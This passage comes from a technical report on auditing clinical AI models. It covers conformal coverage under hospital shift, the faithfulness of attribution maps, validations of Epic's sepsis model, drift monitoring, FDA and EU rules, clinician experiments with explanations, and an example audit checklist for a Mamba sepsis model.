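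The coverage guarantee doesn't apply to single-diagnosis sets alone either. Suppose the prediction set lists both possible diagnoses for 300 of 1,000 patients and only one for the other 700. The sets listing both always include the correct diagnosis, so if overall coverage is 90%, all 100 errors are among the 700 single-diagnosis sets, and about 14% of those are wrong. An auditor can check this by computing coverage separately for each set size, as *Evidential Uncertainty Sets in Deep Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction* (2024) does.

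Calibrating separate thresholds for ill and healthy patients gives each group its own coverage guarantee, but it needs enough ill patients. With a prevalence of 2%, 999 calibration patients include about 20 who are ill, and q for this group is the 19th smallest of their 20 scores. Coverage averaged over possible calibration sets is still at least 90%, but with one particular set of 20 ill patients it could be as low as 75%.

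#### After a change of hospital

Exchangeability fails when the new patients come from a different population. Suppose the hypothetical pneumonia model always gives 95% to the answer that the portable machine's mark suggests. At hospital A that answer is right for 950 of 1,000 patients, so the 900th smallest calibration score is 0.05, and every set contains exactly one answer. The sets contain the right answer for 95% of patients at hospital A and 50% at hospital B, but nothing in the output changes to warn the clinician.

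Health-record models face real shifts of this kind. Jeanselme and colleagues took a Mamba model pretrained at Stanford and fitted only its final classifier on Columbia data. It consistently did worse than the same design pretrained at Columbia, and worse than the conventional model. The two hospitals' records differ greatly. Columbia's patients had contacts recorded on an average of 118 days a year, compared with 29 for Stanford's.

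In Kim and Park's eICU data, patients who died generally had measurements such as blood pressure and pH taken more often and more recently than survivors. A hospital that measures everyone hourly would therefore give the model different inputs for equally ill patients, which could also break the conformal guarantee. Recalibrating on recent local patients would restore the guarantee for as long as later patients resemble them, but it would not make the model better at separating the ill from the healthy.

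A search of preprints found no study that applies conformal prediction to a Mamba or S4 model on medical data. The method's coverage guarantee does not depend on the model's architecture, but the size of its prediction sets does. If an SSM distinguishes poorly between two classes of patients, most of its sets will contain both classes.

### Predictions that repeat as the record grows

An SSM can update its prediction after every new entry, which in intensive care could mean hundreds of predictions for one patient. Predictions for the same patient aren't independent, so 999 predictions from 20 patients contain much less information than one prediction each from 999 patients, and the exchangeability argument doesn't apply to the repeated predictions. *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) cites dependence between observations as one reason standard assumptions generally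 fail for time series.

False alarms also accumulate. At a specificity of 90%, a healthy patient who gets one prediction a day has a 52% chance of at least one false alarm in a week, if the errors are independent. In practice the errors are correlated, which lowers this figure but means that some patients get false alarms day after day. Similarly, prediction sets with 90% coverage at each hour can be right throughout the day for far fewer than 90% of patients. If the errors were independent, 92% of patients would have at least one wrong set in 24 hours.

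One remedy is to give each of the 999 calibration patients a single score, the worst of their whole stay, and again take the 900th smallest. For at least 90% of new patients, every set during the stay will then contain the truth. This makes the sets larger, which leads to more abstention.

Other methods adjust q as results come in. *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (2025) assumes that the true value becomes known at the next time step. This suits a forecast of the next glucose reading but not a forecast of death within 30 days, because the patient may need hundreds of decisions before the outcome is known.

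Published measurements barely address this problem. Kim and Park made one prediction per patient, at 48 hours. Jeanselme and colleagues intend their models for repeated predictions, so they computed confidence intervals by resampling predictions rather than patients. They warn that this may understate the uncertainty for new patients. Their results on the schizophrenia task suggest that the standard error could be understated roughly fourfold. The cohort had 3,270 patients, which would put about 980 in the test set, and 980 separate patients would give a standard error about four times the 0.005 reported for Mamba's AUROC.

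Neither study reports how calibration changes as a patient's record gets longer. An auditor could check this by drawing separate calibration curves for predictions made 6, 12, 24 and 48 hours after admission. But patients who recover quickly go home, which also changes the mix of patients, so the auditor would again need to add routine entries to the same records to isolate the effect of forgetting.

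### Why a convincing map does not make a prediction correct

An attribution map explains how the model arrived at its logit equally well whether the logit is right or wrong. MambaLRP distributes a logit of 2.2, a risk of 90%, among the entries of a record whether or not the patient has the disease. If ten patients have the same entries and the model gives each a risk of 90%, their maps are identical, but even if the model is perfectly calibrated, we would expect one of the ten not to have the disease.

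The map can also stay the same when the probability changes. The recalibration that lowered a risk from 40% to 11% subtracted a constant from the logit. This does not change the gradient, so every input keeps the same MambaLRP score. A clinician looking only at the map could not tell the corrected prediction from the original, which overstated the odds of disease more than fivefold.

A relevance map can still give a reason to distrust a prediction. If a faithful map puts most of the relevance on the portable machine's mark, the clinician should disregard the prediction, even if it is correct. If the map highlights the lungs, the model may have used the right region but classified it incorrectly.

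Studies that illustrate their models with a few selected cases can't show whether maps help clinicians catch errors. Kim and Park, for example, show which parts of the record their model kept for one survivor and one patient who died, both chosen from the correctly classified patients. A better test would show clinicians a mix of right and wrong predictions with the same predicted risk, half with maps and half without, and count how many wrong predictions they reject in each half.

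## What must be shown before and during clinical use?

Before an SSM guides treatment, the hospital needs results from external validation, a silent run on live data, and a prospective study of decisions and outcomes. The hospital then has to monitor the model for as long as staff use it.

No SSM appears to have gone through all of this. The best-documented example is Epic Systems' model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many US hospitals use Epic's record software. The model's first version is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and the second consists of decision trees. Neither is an SSM, so the case does not show how accurate an SSM would be, but an SSM could have the same faults.

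### External validation

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from studies at three sites. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and reported an AUROC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, so only about 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis.

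The difference has several possible causes. Epic developed the model on data from 2013 to 2015, and the Michigan patients came from 2018 and 2019. Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers, in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, accepts Epic's analysis but objects to its use of billing codes to define sepsis. The meta-analysis gives a pooled AUROC of 0.65, but nearly all the variation between results is due to real differences rather than chance, so a hospital can't use the average to predict its own result.

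External validation can also miss a fault if it counts predictions that come too late. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 Michigan hospital stays and varied how late a prediction could come and still count.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
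| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of stays, so alerts on randomly chosen patients would have been correct about as often as the model's early alerts. The first version used antibiotics as an input, much like the hypothetical sepsis model that detects antibiotic orders. Earlier predictions also use less data, which may explain part of the drop. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic responded that other organisations had used the model in different workflows and published benefits for patients.

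### A silent run on live data

In a silent run, the model scores current patients but staff don't see the scores. This tests the model on live results, which can arrive late or not at all, rather than on complete and tidy stored records. The run shows whether the model gets its inputs in time, how many alerts staff would receive, and which threshold suits the hospital.

Wong, Currey and colleagues found problems of this kind in the second version of Epic's sepsis model (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). They followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own past records.

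| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that detects 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with an alert who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have detected fewer than 60% of its cases. The last row covers patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. The model gives no reliable score for these patients, so it could not have warned anyone about them, and the AUROC excludes them.

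The workload also depends on how one counts. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports another test of the second version, with an AUROC of 0.86 per hospital stay but 0.62 per prediction, and about 24 false alerts for every true one.

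The four health systems ran the first version silently in the background, but the second was already sending alerts because the health systems depended on a sepsis alarm for care. Those alerts can make the model look more accurate than it is. The study's definition of sepsis requires a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order them can help make the patient count as a case. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. A silent run before launch avoids this bias.

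### Decisions and outcomes

A silent run can't show whether patients benefit, because nobody acts on the scores. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, studied this by randomising 598 emergency patients at one hospital. For half, a sepsis warning appeared in the record and the software notified a pharmacist. The others received standard care. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that the system was Epic's and that its alerts were silenced in the standard care group.

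Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. They also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (a median of 24.1 days, compared with 22.5). Overall antibiotic use did not differ.

The trial took place in 2019, so it must have used the first version, which had an AUROC of 0.63 in Michigan that year. A model with poor accuracy at one hospital may still help at another, particularly if a pharmacist follows up each alert. But the trial can't separate the effect of the model from that of the pharmacist. A gain of 1.6 days is also surprisingly large for antibiotics given 42 minutes sooner, and a larger trial at several hospitals would show whether it can be reproduced. The four-system study of the second version did not measure outcomes.

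### Monitoring after launch

Records and treatments keep changing after a trial ends. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, tested several models, but not Mamba, on patients admitted five to nine years after the training period. On tasks where performance declined, the AUROC fell by an average of 3% for a pretrained Transformer and 7% for a model based on event counts.

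A hospital that waits for outcomes before checking its model may notice a problem too late. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, 2025) therefore built a monitoring system that doesn't need outcomes. They used the records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals and an LSTM that predicted every day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks.

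1. The detector collects the model's predictions for a reference group and for recent patients.
2. A statistical test, maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are.
3. The detector repeats the test every day on the latest 14 days, roughly the average length of stay.
4. If it finds a shift, the system retrains the model on recent patients.

The best settings tried were updates every 120 days on the previous 60 days of data, a significance threshold of 0.01, and 1,000 hospital encounters per test. A daily test at that threshold still allows three or four false alarms a year, although overlapping windows would make them cluster.

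The detector found shifts between types of hospital, and also after one hospital changed how often it ordered certain blood tests. One such change lowered the AUROC by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier years showed no shift, but the 14-day window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

Subasri and colleagues report that retraining raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving the model unchanged. This can't be a typical gain. The AUROCs they give for groups of diagnoses range from 0.75 to 0.87, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.43 or less, worse than random guessing. The figure may be a misprint or come from a few windows with very few deaths. The study replayed old records, so no clinician saw the predictions, and the researchers appear to have tuned the update settings on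 the same period they used to evaluate them.

A detector that monitors only predictions can miss a drop in accuracy. At hospital A, the pneumonia model that relies on a portable machine's mark predicts pneumonia for 230 of 1,000 patients. Suppose another hospital has the same share of pneumonia patients and uses its portable machine for 23% of patients, regardless of how ill they are. The model again predicts pneumonia for 230 of 1,000, so the detector finds no change. But accuracy falls from 95% to 66%, and the AUROC to 0.5. The hospital would discover the drop only by checking a sample of diagnoses.

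Monitoring the inputs as well would catch some other faults. For a Mamba record model, the hospital could track the share of entries the software drops and the average step size for common codes. The number of alerts is even easier to track. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts before and during the pandemic.

Retraining has risks. Subasri and colleagues found that longer training made the model lose patterns it had learned earlier. If alerts have changed treatment, a retrained model can also learn that flagged patients tend to survive and start predicting lower risk for them.

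### What the rules ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. Its main guidance on AI across a product's life is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft whose recommendations are not binding. The draft includes an example of a model card, a short summary of a model's purpose, performance and limits. In a list of planned guidance, the FDA places the final version on its B-list, which has lower priority than the A-list. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

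The rules for planned changes are further along, since the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final. A manufacturer can describe changes in advance, along with how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan for a Mamba model could cover retraining on recent records, for example, but a new architecture would probably fall outside it.

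Some software for clinicians isn't regulated as a medical device. Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* lists the conditions, including that the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals. A Mamba model for health records might therefore qualify, but one for scans or ECGs can't. The clinician must also be able to understand the basis of a recommendation, which Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* describes as the focus of the FDA's evaluation. This gives developers a reason to add explanations, but an unfaithful explanation may lead clinicians to believe they understand the basis when they don't.

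The FDA relaxed these rules in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026), the new guidance drops two considerations, how urgently the clinician has to decide and automation bias (the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily). Both matter for a sepsis alarm. The agency also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an independent assessor, called a notified body, must review it. Needing this review generally makes an AI device "high-risk" under the AI Act. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has delayed the high-risk duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Annex III includes the triage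 of emergency patients, so a triage model may have to comply by the earlier date. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly.

| | Transparency | Performance | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance | Recommends clear labelling and gives an example model card | Recommends validation results, including for subgroups | Recommends a monitoring plan |
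| EU Medical Device Regulation | Instructions with the intended purpose, limits and remaining risks | Clinical evaluation of safety and performance | Surveillance after launch, with a report at least every one or two years, depending on the class |
| EU AI Act | Instructions with accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output | Suitable accuracy and robustness throughout the product's life | A monitoring system run by the provider; hospitals keep logs for at least six months |

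None of these texts requires feature attributions. The AI Act comes closest, because it requires that users be able to interpret the output correctly, but it does not specify how. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for the uses in Annex III. A manufacturer could therefore comply by providing detailed instructions and good validation results, without attribution heatmaps.

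Reporting guidelines, by contrast, help readers judge a study. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies that develop or test prediction models. Researchers following it should describe the patients, missing data, sample size and performance, including differences between groups, and give enough detail for others to run the model. Both the four-system Epic study and the Toronto study followed it. PROBAST+AI (2025) helps reviewers find bias in a study's patients, predictors, outcomes and analysis. A reviewer applying its questions about predictors to the first Epic model would ask whether antibiotic orders were available before the moment of prediction. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small early studies in live care. Researchers following it should report who used the system, how they were trained, when they followed or rejected its advice, and which errors and harms occurred.

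### The dispute over explanations

Researchers who favour explanations point to faults that test accuracy had hidden. Lapuschkin and colleagues used heatmaps to discover the source tags in horse pictures, which a larger test set from the same source would not have exposed. This argument is strongest when nobody knows which shortcut to look for. But an explanation only suggests where to look. Kamran and colleagues exposed Epic's problem without a heatmap, by changing when they stopped counting predictions.

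Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care*, argue that current methods can't reassure a clinician about an individual patient. A heatmap may highlight part of a lung without showing what the model detected there, and clinicians tend to assume it detected what they would have. Ghassemi and colleagues would rely on thorough validation instead. They still consider explanations useful for finding faults during development, so they disagree with the first group mainly about using explanations in patient care.

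In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, Rudin (2019) objects to both complex models and explanations of them. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. She argues that simple models often do as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features. Her argument is harder to make for raw ECGs and scans, where a single voltage or pixel means little. She does, however, describe interpretable networks that compare parts of an image with typical examples.

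The first Epic model complicates this debate because it did badly in Michigan even though it was a logistic regression, which is among the easiest kinds of model to interpret. Rudin would still call it a black box because Epic kept it proprietary. If outside researchers could have read the weights, they might have questioned the model's use of antibiotic orders earlier. But they could not have learned from the weights alone how often doctors order antibiotics before a patient meets the sepsis criteria, so the model would have needed the same validation.

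A simple model trained on the same patients is a useful minimum standard for a Mamba record model. If the Mamba model is hardly more accurate, Rudin's argument is a good reason to use the simple one. If the Mamba model is clearly better, explanations can help the auditor look for shortcuts, but the decision to use the model should depend on validation. The explanations also need to be validated. In *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, Di Martino and Delmastro (2022) found several studies that applied explanation methods to health data without assessing the explanations.

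### Experiments with clinicians

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a biased model. The researchers asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of acute respiratory failure in short written cases with chest X-rays. Some cases came with a model's predictions, and some of those also had heatmaps. The researchers deliberately biased some of the models. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

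| Help from the model | Change in diagnostic accuracy (73.0% without help) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, heatmaps improved accuracy by only 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped modestly, but they did not prevent most of the harm. About two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI models could be biased in this way. Heatmaps of X-rays are also poor at revealing age bias, because they can highlight bones or soft tissue but can't indicate that the patient looks old. An explanation of a health record could include age explicitly, which might make the bias easier to notice.

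Prinster and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, randomised 220 physicians to chest X-ray explanations that either marked the relevant area or showed similar examples from past patients. Marking the area led to more accurate diagnoses when the AI's advice was correct, but it also made physicians quicker to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. In a study of intensive care records, Nagendran and colleagues (2023) asked 86 doctors to choose drug doses. The AI's recommendations strongly influenced the doses, but adding an explanation made no clear difference, and how useful the doctors found the explanation did not predict how much it affected them.

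These experiments used simulated cases, and none tested an SSM or MambaLRP. They still give a reason to measure how clinicians respond to wrong predictions, because satisfaction surveys and results on correct predictions can make an explanation look safer than it is.

### An example audit record

Suppose a hospital wants to use a Mamba model to predict from inpatient records whether a patient will develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. Each alert prompts a nurse to examine the patient. The criteria below are invented, and a real hospital would set its own before seeing any results.

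| Test | Pass criterion | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A written plan names the patients, the time of prediction, the response to an alert and the action threshold (10% here) | Sepsis lead, nurses and patient representatives |
| Inputs | The software drops less than 1% of entries, and all laboratory units are correct | Hospital data team |
| Prefix test | Changing later events leaves earlier scores unchanged, and the test detects a deliberate leak | Engineer from outside the development team |
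| Treatment shortcut | AUROC is at least 0.75 before the first culture, lactate, fluid or antibiotic order | Independent statistician |
| Memory | Adding 300 routine entries changes the effect of an old immune disorder on the logit by less than 20% | Independent statistician and sepsis lead |
| Faithfulness | Deletion tests with two kinds of replacement give a positive ΔA for at least 95% of records | Independent auditor |
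| Validation at another hospital and in a later year | Net benefit is better than for a simple model, for treating everyone and for treating no one; predicted risks are within 25% of observed rates in every patient group | Independent statistician |
| Three-month silent run | At least 10% of alerts are correct, nurses would get no more than two per shift, and 90% of sepsis patients have a usable score before onset | Head nurse and safety committee |
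| Clinician experiment | Clinicians reject at least as many wrong predictions with explanations as without them | Safety committee |
| Randomised trial | Patients with sepsis get treatment sooner, other patients don't get more antibiotics, and survival is no worse | Independent trial board |
| Monthly monitoring | Calibration stays within the validation limits, and the number of alerts stays within 25% of the silent run | Safety committee, which can switch the model off |
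| Retraining | The new version passes every test from inputs to silent run, and the change is within the plan the regulator accepted | Safety committee |

The consequences of failing depend on the test. Suppose the AUROC is 0.86 for all predictions made before patients meet the sepsis criteria, but 0.61 for those made before the first order. The model fails the treatment shortcut test, so the hospital should not begin a silent run, however good the other results are. If the model fails only the faithfulness test, the hospital can continue without showing explanations to clinicians, skipping the clinician experiment and running the randomised trial with alerts alone.
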